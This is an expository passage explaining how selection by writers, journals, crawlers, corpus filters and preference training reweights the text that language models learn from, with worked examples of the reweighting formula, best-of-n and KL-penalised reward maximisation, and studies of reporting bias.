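# How selecting published text changes what later language models learn

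## From written text to training data

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Developers train it on a corpus, a very large collection of text that comes mostly from the public web. The corpus largely determines what the model can write, and no corpus contains everything people have written. Writers throw away drafts, editors reject manuscripts, websites delete posts, and corpus builders discard many of the pages they download. Language models now write some of the web's text, so one model's output can go through the same selection and become training data for a later model.

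The corpus remains just as important with newer training methods. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the varied techniques of current AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data.

### How a model learns from a corpus

Before training starts, a program called a tokenizer cuts every text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Most developers use byte-pair encoding, a method adapted from a compression algorithm, which builds tokens by joining characters that often appear together. In *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026) measured an average of 4.75 bytes (a byte is roughly one English letter) per token on 50,000 samples of web text.

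The model then gets the tokens up to some point in a text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model gets the first three words, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The average over all tokens is the cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to lower that average.

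Minimising the loss teaches a model about the frequencies in its corpus. Suppose a corpus contains 100 research reports with the words "the treatment had", and that "a" comes next in 70 of them (a clear effect, a modest effect) and "no" in the other 30. A model that gives "a" a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.1 has a small loss on the 70 and a large loss on the 30, for an average of 0.76. An even split gives an average of 0.69. The lowest possible average is 0.61, which requires probabilities of exactly 0.7 and 0.3. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) shows more generally that, for every context in the corpus, the only predictions that minimise the loss are the corpus's own probabilities for the next word.

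The gap between a model's loss and that minimum is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q, it is the sum over all outcomes x of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when the distributions are equal and grows as Q gives too little probability to outcomes that are common under P. In the example, predicting 0.9 and 0.1 when the corpus has 0.7 and 0.3 adds 0.15 to the loss. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.12, so their order matters.

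Real models only partly match the next-token frequencies in their training data. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compared the predictions of Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with counts from its training corpus. The two agreed almost perfectly for a fifth of the test contexts, and agreement generally improved with larger models and longer training. That proportion does not apply to ordinary text, because Izzo deliberately oversampled strings that recur, and most strings of twenty tokens or more appear only once even in a huge corpus.

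Some of the mismatch is harmless. If a string occurs only once, its single continuation has a raw frequency of 100 per cent, and it is sensible for a model to give some probability to other plausible continuations. But Izzo also found poor agreement for some contexts that occur at least 10,000 times. Among these, the largest model matched the real continuations less well when they were more varied, and better when the context was longer. This complicates tracing selection, because selection shifts the proportions among continuations, and a model may reproduce those proportions least accurately where there are many continuations. The Pythia models are small by current standards, and whether today's largest models have the same weakness is an open question.

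### The points where a text can drop out

When a social science experiment finds that a treatment had no effect and the result is never published, the most likely reason is that the researcher never wrote it up. *Publication bias in the social sciences* (2014) examined experiments whose proposals had all passed rigorous peer review. It found that researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null ones, and that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published.

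People also hold back everyday writing. *Self-Censorship on Facebook* tracked what users typed but did not publish, and found that 71 per cent of 3.9 million users did this at least once in 17 days. They held back posts more often than comments, so even these small decisions favour some kinds of text over others.

Suppose she does write the report, but a journal editor rejects it and she posts it on a discussion site instead. Moderators may remove it, or the site may rank it so low that hardly anyone reads it, links to it or copies it. The next step is crawling, in which a program downloads web pages in bulk. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, keeps the best-known public archive of such pages. Its crawler may never find her page, or the site's owner may have disallowed crawling.

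Text that reaches the archive can still be filtered out. *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) describes how the builders of seven popular open corpora processed Common Crawl's pages. The builders extract the text from each page, apply simple rules to remove unwanted text, such as very short texts or those in the wrong language, and remove pages that are identical or nearly identical to others. Some then run a quality classifier, a small model that scores each page by its similarity to text the builders consider good, and keep the high-scoring pages. The simple rules can be crude. One removes any text containing a curly bracket, which the builders treat as a sign of computer code, so a report could be removed just for quoting a few lines of its author's statistics script.

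If a language model wrote the report, the process starts earlier, with how developers trained that model. In pretraining, the large first stage, the model learns to predict the next token over the whole corpus. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows a model at this stage completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model gives the right name, then continues with unrelated fragments of web text.

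Preference training comes later and makes the model produce outputs that people prefer. Usually, people compare answers to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts, as a single number, how much people would like a text. The language model then generates several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the tokens of the high-scoring answers more likely. Some methods learn from the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. Developers can also use a reward model after training to score several answers and show the user only the best one. The user may ask for a few versions and keep one. The machine's report then goes through the same editors, moderators, crawlers and filters as the scientist's.

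### Source, published and training distributions

We can distinguish three distributions, each of which assigns a probability to every possible text. The source distribution covers all texts that people write or machines generate, before anyone selects among them. The published distribution covers what remains after writers, editors and platforms have made their choices, and the training distribution covers what is in the corpus after crawling and filtering. An abandoned draft is in the source distribution, but a finding that nobody writes up is not, because there is no text to drop. The effect on the corpus is much the same in both cases.

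If the 100 reports are everything researchers wrote, and half of the 30 with "no" are lost before reaching the corpus, the corpus holds 70 and 15, and the best possible predictions become 0.82 and 0.18. The general rule depends only on each text's relative chance of being kept, called its selection weight. Nothing in the corpus shows that the other 15 reports are missing. A model that fits the corpus perfectly will therefore understate how often treatments fail, and a bigger model of the same kind, trained on more text that went through the same selection, will reproduce the error more closely.

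Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves a matching result for public text. A learner that minimises cross-entropy on a collection of published texts recovers the published next-token probabilities if it can represent them. Otherwise, it learns the closest probabilities it can represent, as measured by KL divergence. The result describes ideal training, and Izzo's measurements show that actual training falls short of that ideal.

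Riis counts corpus curation among the processes that shape the public record, but keeping it separate is useful in practice. A page can stay public for years without appearing in any corpus, and a researcher who samples the web is then studying different text from what the models learn. One published distribution can also produce many training distributions, as with the seven corpora built from Common Crawl.

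Once machines write part of the published text, later models learn from the selected outputs of earlier ones. The danger researchers discuss most is model collapse, which here means a loss of rare content, variety or quality when models train repeatedly on model output. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of collapse. Some count any rise in error as collapse, while others require error to grow without limit. They describe two research groups that looked at the same curve, in which error rose and then levelled off, and disagreed about whether the model had collapsed. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) also notes that the field has no general definition. Reports of collapse are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers measured.

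### Selection, rewriting and new authors

If web pages grow more cheerful over a few years, selection is only one possible cause. Platforms may have begun to bury gloomy posts, which would be selection. But people may also be writing as gloomily as ever and then asking a chatbot to polish the draft, or chatbots may be writing pages that no person would have written. A count of cheerful pages could be the same in all three cases.

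Unlike rewriting or the arrival of a new kind of author, selection works only on texts that already exist. It can make a kind of text rarer or more common, or remove it altogether, but it cannot add a sentence that nobody wrote. Rewriting replaces one text with another, and the replacement may contain phrases that were extremely rare before. A new kind of author changes the source distribution, so the published text would change even if editors, platforms and filters kept choosing exactly as before.

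In practice, the traces overlap. Mansour and Heckel trained a classifier to tell C4 from FineWeb, two of the corpora built from Common Crawl, and it was right 87 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. They then had a language model rewrite the texts and retrained the classifier on the rewritten versions. Accuracy fell to 83 per cent when the instructions called for sentence-by-sentence rewriting, and to 66 per cent when they allowed more freedom and discouraged lists and line breaks. The rewriting changed the wording and layout but did not remove any texts because of their content, and some of the difference between the two corpora remained.

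Part of that difference came from layout rather than selection. Stripping only the formatting from the original texts lowered the classifier's accuracy to 72 per cent. Layout depends on the software that extracts text from web pages. The extraction tool behind another corpus, DCLM-Baseline, very often inserts line breaks between sentences, which slightly alters the text in a process that mainly selects it.

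The effects of selection are harder to isolate in studies of the live web. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) ran a detector over archived websites and found that positive sentiment was more common in months with more AI text. By mid-2025, roughly a third of new sites contained such text. Their measure combines pages that AI generated with pages that AI helped a person write, so it doesn't separate new authors from rewriting. The finding is also a correlation across months. The archive holds only published pages, so it cannot show what writers discarded, or whether they discarded gloomy text more often than before.

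Preference training also blurs the line between selecting text and writing it. During training, a reward model selects among existing outputs. Afterwards, the model writes in the preferred style on the first attempt, so there are no rejected versions, and to anyone counting words on the web it looks like a new author with a distinctive style. Whether the result counts as selection depends on whether one starts from before or after preference training, and any measurement has to state which starting point it uses.

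To isolate the effect of selection, a researcher needs either the rejected texts or a comparison in which the authors stay the same and only the selection differs. Rejected texts seldom survive, and authors, editors and filters have all been changing at once since 2022. For any observed change in published text or in a corpus, the researcher has to estimate how much of it different selection would have produced if people and machines had written exactly the same texts.

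## How selection changes next-token probabilities

When only the selection changes, elementary probability is enough to calculate the new next-token probabilities from the source distribution and the selection weights alone. The calculation gives exact answers for invented cases, and for real ones it shows which quantities a researcher would have to measure.

### The reweighting formula

Write p(x) for the probability of a text x under the source distribution, w(x) for its selection weight, and E[w] for the average weight of everything written. The published probability of x is then

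p(x) × w(x) / E[w].

Multiplying by w(x) favours the texts that selectors tend to keep, and dividing by E[w] makes the probabilities sum to one again. Andrews and Kasy (2017) derive this formula for scientific journals in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, where w(x) is the probability that a study with result x gets published. They do not separate the researcher's decision to submit from the journal's decision to accept, and the formula does not require it.

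In a hypothetical field, a study reports a "significant" result (one that chance alone would seldom produce) with probability 0.3. A journal publishes each significant study with probability 0.9 and each other study with probability 0.3. Of 1,000 studies, 300 are significant, and the journal publishes 270 of those and 210 of the other 700. "Significant" therefore appears in 270 of the 480 published reports, a probability of 0.5625, compared with 0.3 among all studies.

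Only the ratio of the weights matters. A journal with a tenth of the space, which published significant reports with probability 0.09 and others with probability 0.03, would print the same proportions. When several selectors act in sequence, their weights multiply. If a corpus filter then keeps significant reports at twice the rate of the others, the combined ratio is six to one, and the probability of "significant" rises to 0.72.

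Selection in some fields is much stronger than three to one. Andrews and Kasy estimate from replication projects in experimental economics and psychology that significant results were over 30 times more likely to be published than insignificant ones. A ratio of 30 would raise the 0.3 in the example to 0.93. Andrews and Kasy also describe an imaginary journal that prints every significant result and a tenth of the rest. If a treatment has no effect, 5 per cent of studies will still be significant by chance at the usual cutoff, and they would make up 34 per cent of the studies published in that journal.

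Editors may also base decisions on things the text doesn't show, such as their private opinion of the author. The formula still holds, with w(x) then being the average chance of being kept across all submissions with the text x.

### From whole texts to the next token

The formula applies to complete texts, while a language model predicts one token at a time. Prefix probabilities connect the two. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) defines the prefix probability of a string as the probability that a text begins with that string. It is the sum of the probabilities of all complete texts with that beginning. The probability of a token v after a prefix s is the prefix probability of s followed by v, divided by the prefix probability of s.

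Selection multiplies the prefix probability of s by E[w | s] / E[w], where E[w | s] is the average weight of source texts that begin with s. It does the same to s followed by v, with E[w | s, v] in place of E[w | s]. In the division E[w] cancels, so the new probability of v after s is

p(v | s) × E[w | s, v] / E[w | s].

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) reach the same result in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* for a language model whose complete outputs are reweighted by a function of the whole text. E[w | s, v] averages w over every way the text might continue after v, so a token becomes more common whenever texts that contain it at that point are more likely to survive than other continuations of s, whatever the reason. The multipliers average exactly one when weighted by the tokens' old probabilities, so if some tokens become more likely,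 others must become less likely.

Suppose that 10 per cent of all reports open with the word "Strikingly", and that 80 per cent of those are significant. The average weight of such a report is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, while the average over all reports is 0.48. The multiplier is 0.78 / 0.48, or 1.625, so "Strikingly" opens 16.25 per cent of published reports, compared with 10 per cent of all reports. Editors selected reports only by their results, but the word became more common because it is correlated with significance.

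Selecting reports by their results can make "Strikingly" a more common opening even if editors have no preference for dramatic prose. Among significant reports, the word opens 26.7 per cent both before and after selection. But a model trained on the published reports learns the higher overall frequency. It also learns that "significant" follows this opening 92 per cent of the time, although the proportion among all reports written is 80 per cent.

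The effect of later text on next-token probabilities is easiest to see when selection is strict. Some software forces a language model's output into a fixed format, such as valid computer code, by blocking any next token that would make a valid text impossible. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, compare this with letting the model finish and discarding invalid texts. In their smallest example, only two texts are valid, "a" and "ba". The model begins with "b" 40 per cent of the time, but it produces a valid text only 1 per cent of the time after "b", compared with 10 per cent after "a". Blocking leaves the probability of "b" at 40 per cent because a valid text is still possible after it. Discarding invalid texts leaves "a" with a total probability of 6 per cent and "ba" with 0.4 per cent, so only about 6 per cent of the remaining texts start with "b". *The Parser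 Already Knows* (2026) also explains that token-by-token blocking distorts probabilities because it ignores how probable the valid continuations are.

Editors, moderators and corpus filters mostly judge finished texts, so the whole-text calculation is the right one for them. It is also harder to carry out, because E[w | s, v] is a sum over an enormous number of continuations. Zhao and colleagues train an additional function to estimate it, which lets them drop unpromising partial texts and duplicate promising ones during generation. A model trained on published text doesn't need this estimate, because the corpus frequencies already include the multiplier and ordinary next-token training learns it from them.

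### Selection on the context and selection on the continuation

Some selectors choose texts by topic, regardless of what the texts report. Suppose half of the source reports are headed "Vaccines" and half "School meals", and that 40 per cent of the vaccine reports and 20 per cent of the school-meal reports have significant results, which again makes 30 per cent overall. A journal accepts 60 per cent of the vaccine reports and 20 per cent of the school-meal reports, whatever their results. Vaccine reports then make up 75 per cent of published reports.

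Once the prefix includes the heading, though, every continuation has the same weight, so E[w | s, v] equals E[w | s] and the multiplier is one. As before, 40 per cent of vaccine reports are significant. Vaccine reports make up a larger share of the journal's text, but a model trained on it should still make the same predictions within them.

The editor who selects on results, with weights of 0.9 for significant results and 0.3 for others, raises the probability of a significant result from 0.40 to 0.67 after the heading "Vaccines" and from 0.20 to 0.43 after "School meals". Vaccine reports also rise from 50 to 56 per cent of published reports, even though the editor does not select on topic, because they more often have significant results. Selection on the continuation thus changes both what follows a context and how often the context occurs.

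Selecting on topic leaves next-token probabilities unchanged only if the prefix reveals the topic. Given a passage from the journal that selects on topic, with the heading cut off and no other clue, the probability of "significant" is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.35, up from 0.30. Andrews and Kasy address the same problem by letting publication depend on a study's subject or design and applying the formula within each category. For a language model, the words so far have to reveal the category. A ban on a named subject may come close to meeting this condition, but a preference for good writing does not, because a text's quality still depends on its last paragraph.

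### Texts that selection removes completely

Anyone who knows the weights can undo the selection by dividing each published probability by its weight and renormalising. In the first example, dividing 270 by 0.9 recovers the 300 significant studies, and dividing 210 by 0.3 recovers the 700 others. Statisticians use the same correction in importance sampling, which estimates an average over one distribution from samples of another. As Re and colleagues describe it, the method requires the sampled distribution to give a positive probability to every text that contributes to the average.

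A weight of zero breaks this condition. If the journal rejects every insignificant study, all of its reports are significant, whether the source share was 30 per cent or 3. With no insignificant reports to reweight, no calculation on the published reports can distinguish the two cases. The proportions among texts that had some chance of publication can still be calculated, such as the 26.7 per cent of significant reports that open with "Strikingly". A model trained on such a journal may well give some probability to "not significant", because the phrase appeared elsewhere in its training data or because it generalised from similar sentences, but the missing studies contribute nothing to that probability.

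Very small weights cause a milder form of the same problem. If the chance of publication for insignificant studies is lowered to 0.003, about 8 of every 1,000 published reports will be insignificant. The correction counts each of them 300 times as heavily as a significant one. The resulting estimate is right on average, but one insignificant report more or fewer changes it noticeably.

All of this requires knowing the weights, and nobody knows them for most web text. They are easier to estimate for journals because researchers can repeat a study. Andrews and Kasy use the fact that, without selection, an original result of a and a replication of b should be as common as an original of b and a replication of a. If selection acts only on the original, any imbalance between the two gives the ratio of the publication probabilities for a and b. This method doesn't work for deleted forum posts because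 they have no replications.

### The weights of common selectors

So far the weights have been arbitrary, but many real procedures score each text and then select by that score, which lets us calculate the weights. We scale the weights to average one, so that each weight is the factor by which selection multiplies a text's probability.

A **threshold** keeps every text that scores above a cutoff. If a share s of the source passes, each passing text has weight 1/s and each failing text has weight zero. The KL divergence of the result from the source is log(1/s). Keeping the best-scoring tenth therefore makes each kept text ten times as probable and gives a divergence of about 2.3. The kept texts stay in the same proportions to one another, so a text that was twice as common as another still is.

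**Best-of-n** selection draws n independent outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact distribution of the selected output when no two outputs have equal scores. Let F be the probability that a random output scores no higher than a given output x, and G the probability that it scores strictly lower. Then x is selected with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ, because all n draws must score no higher than x and at least one must be x itself. If x is very improbable, selection multiplies its probability by about n × Fⁿ⁻¹. With n = 4, this factor is 0.5 for an output at the median, 2.9 for one at the 90th percentile, and almost 4 for one at the very top. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that the factor never exceeds n. It depends only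 on how the outputs rank, not on the size of their scores (*Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, 2024).

The approximate weight also yields a formula for how far best-of-n moves a distribution, measured by KL divergence. If outputs are ranked by percentile u, from 0 to 1, selection gives them the density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1) log u under that density. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues prove that this expression, which many papers used as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound, because the derivation assumes that each output has negligible probability.

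Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most double the probability of the better output, however large n is, so the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 3.6 at n = 100. They also show that the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely output. The formula should therefore be close for long texts when n is moderate, because each text has a tiny probability, but it can be far off for one-word answers.

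Scores with many ties need a different formula. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the one for outputs that either pass or fail. With n draws and a pass rate s, a passing text has weight (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)/s and a failing one has weight (1 − s)ⁿ⁻¹. As n grows, these weights approach those of a threshold. For example, a researcher who runs four independent analyses, each significant with probability 0.3, and writes up a significant one if any exists, will report significance 76 per cent of the time.

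People choosing among drafts are less consistent than a maximum. The usual description is the **Bradley–Terry rule**, under which the probability of choosing a candidate is e raised to its reward, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all candidates. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, apply it to the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for a prompt. The user enlarges a favourite, and only enlarged pictures enter a dataset called JourneyDB. With K candidates, the weight of x is the average, over the K − 1 rivals, of

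K × exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + the sum of exp(r) over the rivals).

The fraction is always below one, so the weight stays below K. A user who sees four pictures cannot make any picture more than four times as common in one round, however strongly they prefer it. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) observes that a text has a weight above one when the choice favours it over typical rivals.

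As K grows, the law of large numbers takes over. The rivals' average of exp(r) settles at its mean in the source distribution, the contribution of x itself to the denominator becomes negligible, and the weight tends to exp(r(x)) / E[exp(r)]. This is exponential reweighting. Give a significant report a reward of log 3 and any other report a reward of zero, so that the exponentials stand at three to one, as the journal's weights did. One round of selection then has these effects on the original probability of 0.3:

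| Selector | Largest possible weight | Probability of "significant" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry choice between 2 | 2 | 0.405 |
| Bradley–Terry choice among 4 | 4 | 0.480 |
| Exponential reweighting (K without limit) | no fixed limit | 0.5625 |
| Best of 4 | 4 | 0.760 |
| Threshold that only significant reports pass | 1/s | 1 |

The limit of 0.5625 is the same as the journal's figure. An editor who considers papers one by one and accepts one kind at three times the rate of the other changes the published proportions just as much as a reader who picks one favourite from a very large pile by the Bradley–Terry rule.

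How quickly the distribution approaches the limit depends on how strongly the rewards differ. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses the same choice rule with the rewards divided by a temperature λ. High temperatures make the choice nearly random, and the rule becomes best-of-n as λ approaches zero. For any fixed λ, the KL divergence between the limit and the actual distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of candidates. But a low temperature requires many candidates, because the top text can be chosen only if it is among them. Falahati and colleagues bound the error in the weights themselves. For bounded rewards, this error shrinks at least as fast as the square root of log K / K on high-reward texts.

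Under best-of-n and the Bradley–Terry choice, unlike at the journal, a report's weight depends on the other reports it is compared with. A report that wins most comparisons now will have a lower weight once the other reports improve, so a second round of selection needs new weights, whereas the journal's 0.9 and 0.3 could stay the same.

### Maximising reward with a KL penalty

Preference training also produces exponential reweighting. Developers usually maximise the average reward of a model's outputs minus a penalty, which is a constant β times the KL divergence of the new model from the original. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty, the best possible model puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. This happens even if the reward captures human preferences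 perfectly, because any probability on a lower-reward text lowers the average.

With the penalty, the optimum is

q(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where p is the original model and Z is the sum of p(x) × exp(r(x)/β) over all texts. To see why, take any candidate model π. Its score is the sum over all texts of π(x) × [r(x) − β log(π(x)/p(x))]. Since r(x) equals β log exp(r(x)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm, and the score becomes −β times the sum of π(x) × log[π(x) / (p(x) exp(r(x)/β))]. The expression under π(x) in that logarithm is Z × q(x). Taking Z out leaves

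β log Z − β × KL(π, q).

The first term is the same for every π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals q, so only q attains the maximum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof and describes the result as long established in neighbouring fields.

The smaller the constant β, the stronger the selection. With the example's rewards, the probability is 0.43 at β = 2, 0.5625 at β = 1 (as before), and 0.79 at β = 0.5. Any biases a reward model has learned also enter the exponent, so a small β magnifies them.

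Korbak and colleagues interpret q as the result of Bayesian inference, which updates a probability on new evidence. The original model is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the evidence, and q is the posterior. In their derivation, rewards are never positive, so when β = 1, exp(r(x)) lies between zero and one and can serve as a probability. If r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that x is inoffensive, then q is the distribution of the original model's texts given that they are inoffensive. Similarly, the journal's published distribution is the distribution of studies given that they were accepted. Bayes' rule gives 0.5625 for a prior of 0.3 and acceptance rates of 0.9 and 0.3.

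This reading separates deciding which distribution a model should have from finding a model that comes close to it. A developer can fail at either. It also treats filtering like training, since discarding unacceptable outputs and drawing again is another way to sample from a posterior. For a dialogue system that must never swear, the target distribution gives texts with curses probability zero and keeps the relative probabilities of all other texts the same.

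The formula for q holds whether or not one accepts the interpretation. A reward model's output is not usually the logarithm of a real acceptance rate, and Korbak and colleagues call exponentiating the reward the standard choice among several. The value of β is also a choice. Halving it amounts to counting the same evidence twice, as if each study had to pass two independent editors with identical tastes. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little guidance on such choices and does not yet explain why reward in experiments grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

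Best-of-n has only approximately this form. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) relates n to an effective β, using approximations for the upper tail of the rewards. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three possible outputs, with probabilities 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05, where best-of-n falls clearly short of the best trade-off between reward and divergence until n is about 50.

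### What exact learning assumes

The calculations so far assume, as Riis's proof does, that a trained model recovers the published probabilities. Falahati and colleagues make the same assumption and say it is an idealisation, because it requires that the model can represent the target exactly and that training finds the exact optimum. It also requires unlimited data.

Estimates from limited data are least reliable for rare combinations, and selection makes some combinations rarer. Reports that open with "Strikingly" and have an insignificant result make up 2 per cent of all reports written but only 1.25 per cent of those the journal publishes. A sample of 80 published reports would contain one such report on average, and the chance that it contains none is more than a third. A model that copied the frequencies of a sample with none would treat the combination as impossible. Real models assign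 some probability to continuations they have not seen, which avoids this error but also moves their predictions away from the frequencies in published reports.

Selection that should not affect a model's predictions can still change them if the model has too little capacity. Suppose a model cannot use a report's heading to predict the result several pages later. If it is trained on all reports, it does best by predicting "significant" with probability 0.30 everywhere. If it is trained on the journal that favours vaccine studies, it does best with 0.35, for both vaccines and school meals. The journal did not select on results, and "significant" is as frequent within each topic as before. The prediction changes because the model averages over topics it cannot distinguish, and the journal changed their proportions. A change in a small model's predictions is therefore weak evidence that anyone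 selected on the continuation.

The training method also matters when a model cannot match its target. Korbak and colleagues note that a given model may be unable to represent the exponentially reweighted distribution. Ordinary training on selected texts minimises the KL divergence from the selected distribution to the model, which becomes very large if the model assigns almost no probability to some text that selectors kept. Reward maximisation with a KL penalty minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, which heavily penalises producing texts that are rare under the target but penalises leaving out a whole class of acceptable texts much less. Zhao and colleagues estimate both divergences to detect models that have dropped part of their target. Two developers could start from the same model, aim at the same target q, and end up with models that differ in how much variety they keep.

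## Writers and editors who decide what is published

Writers first choose whether to write something at all. People mention what they expect others to find new or interesting and leave out what everyone knows, so how often an event appears in text can differ greatly from how often it happens. Gordon and Van Durme called this discrepancy reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013).

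### What people leave unsaid

Gordon and Van Durme counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time", and mentions of somebody's head outnumbered those of somebody's gallbladder by about a thousand to one.

Their explanation combines two motives. The philosopher Paul Grice held that speakers try to be as informative as necessary and no more, which is why people mention that a pencil is blue but seldom that it is yellow. People also write about what they value, so a report on a forest fire covers the homes it destroyed but rarely the chipmunks it killed.

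Most of this selection happens before anything is written, because people never write about most events, such as each breath they take. The reweighting formula still works if we apply it to events instead of texts and weight each event by the amount of text written about it. Gordon and Van Durme report that the United States had 4.3 million car crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, and that the web text contained 1.7 million mentions of car crashes and 604,000 of plane crashes. That is about 0.4 mentions per car crash and 7,300 per plane crash, or roughly 18,000 times as many for each plane crash. The comparison is only a rough guide, since the mentions include crashes from other years, other countries and fiction.

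News editors also favour events in some regions over others. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) cites an older finding that a disaster in Africa needs 40 times as many deaths as one in Eastern Europe to get the same coverage in American media. *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026) reports that 46 per cent of the landslides covered in German news were in the Global North, while two international sources put the region's share of all landslides at 14 and 24 per cent. If those sources are right, a landslide in the Global North is roughly three to five times as likely to make the German news as one elsewhere.

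Human readers partly correct for this selection. *Hey, guess what* (Chi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied what people conclude when a speaker says that Anahita thanked her boss and adds, "And hey, guess what, she meant it!" Most people who thank their boss mean it, so speakers normally have no reason to say so. A listener may therefore infer that Anahita usually doesn't mean it.

### What language models learn about the obvious

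A program that used word counts to estimate how often things happen would estimate that people murder more often than they breathe. But text also contains indirect evidence about ordinary life. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break.

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) notes that "green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana". A language model that learns this can still predict "yellow" after "the usual colour of a banana is", because it also learns probabilities in context, and people who write those words are deliberately stating the obvious.

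Early tests gave mixed results. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) found that pretrained models were better than raw text counts at judging common things that people rarely mention, but overestimated very rare ones. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that models' predictions of objects' colours were closer to the text than to people's judgements. On average, the models amplified the bias by about 5 per cent for objects with one typical colour and 6 per cent for objects with several. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked much larger models, including GPT-3 and PaLM, for the typical colours of objects. Their results suggest that very large models can overcome this kind of bias, which comes from misleading patterns in which words appear next to each other.

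The problem also affects people. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research on blind people, whose beliefs about the colours of animals reflect the patchy information in what sighted people say.

More recent tests use harder distinctions than colour. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) compared the probabilities that 35 pretrained models gave to sentences about typical, unusual and impossible events, and found that the models did not reliably separate impossible events from merely unusual ones. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested whether models can tell when one statement follows from another, and found that the models made more mistakes when word frequencies were an unhelpful or misleading guide to the answer.

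Chi and colleagues also asked people and models how likely various events are, such as how likely a person who thanks their boss is to mean it, or to be in tears. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is zero for chance agreement and one for perfect agreement. Of 28 combinations of model and method, only GPT-5.4 with reasoning on scored above 0.4 on both typical events (0.43) and atypical ones (0.51). The researchers tested two sizes of GPT-5.4 and four families of open models, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Kappa can also be low when raw agreement is high, if nearly all the answers fall into one category. Chi and colleagues did not trace the disagreements to the training text, so reporting bias is a plausible but unproven cause.

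Kamath and colleagues come closer to a causal test, using image captions. People captioning a photograph seldom write that the cat is left of the dog, or that there are no parrots. The researchers estimate that only 0.1 per cent of captions in LAION, a huge collection from the web, describe a spatial relation, whereas 3.2 per cent contain the word "black". They then asked people to caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Under the instructions from an existing dataset, COCO, 2 captions contained a negation and 2 described a relation in time. When the instructions asked for such information, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. Because the photographs were the same, people following the COCO instructions must have left out information they could have reported.

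Models trained on such captions did badly at what the captions omit. Across 32 versions of one open model, more data and more parameters did not improve spatial or temporal reasoning. Closed models from 2024 did far better. OpenAI's o1 got 98 per cent on the spatial test, though only 65 per cent on negation. Their training data are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the improvement came from scale or from deliberately collected captions. Negations and temporal relations were also rare in a dataset of captions written largely by GPT-4. It contained more spatial descriptions, but some of them confused left and right.

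### Publication bias and registered reports

Publication bias is the tendency for studies with positive results, meaning results that support the hypothesis being tested, to be published more often than other studies. Psychology offers an unusually good comparison because some of its journals accept registered reports. For these, the researcher submits the question and method, reviewers assess them, and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results.

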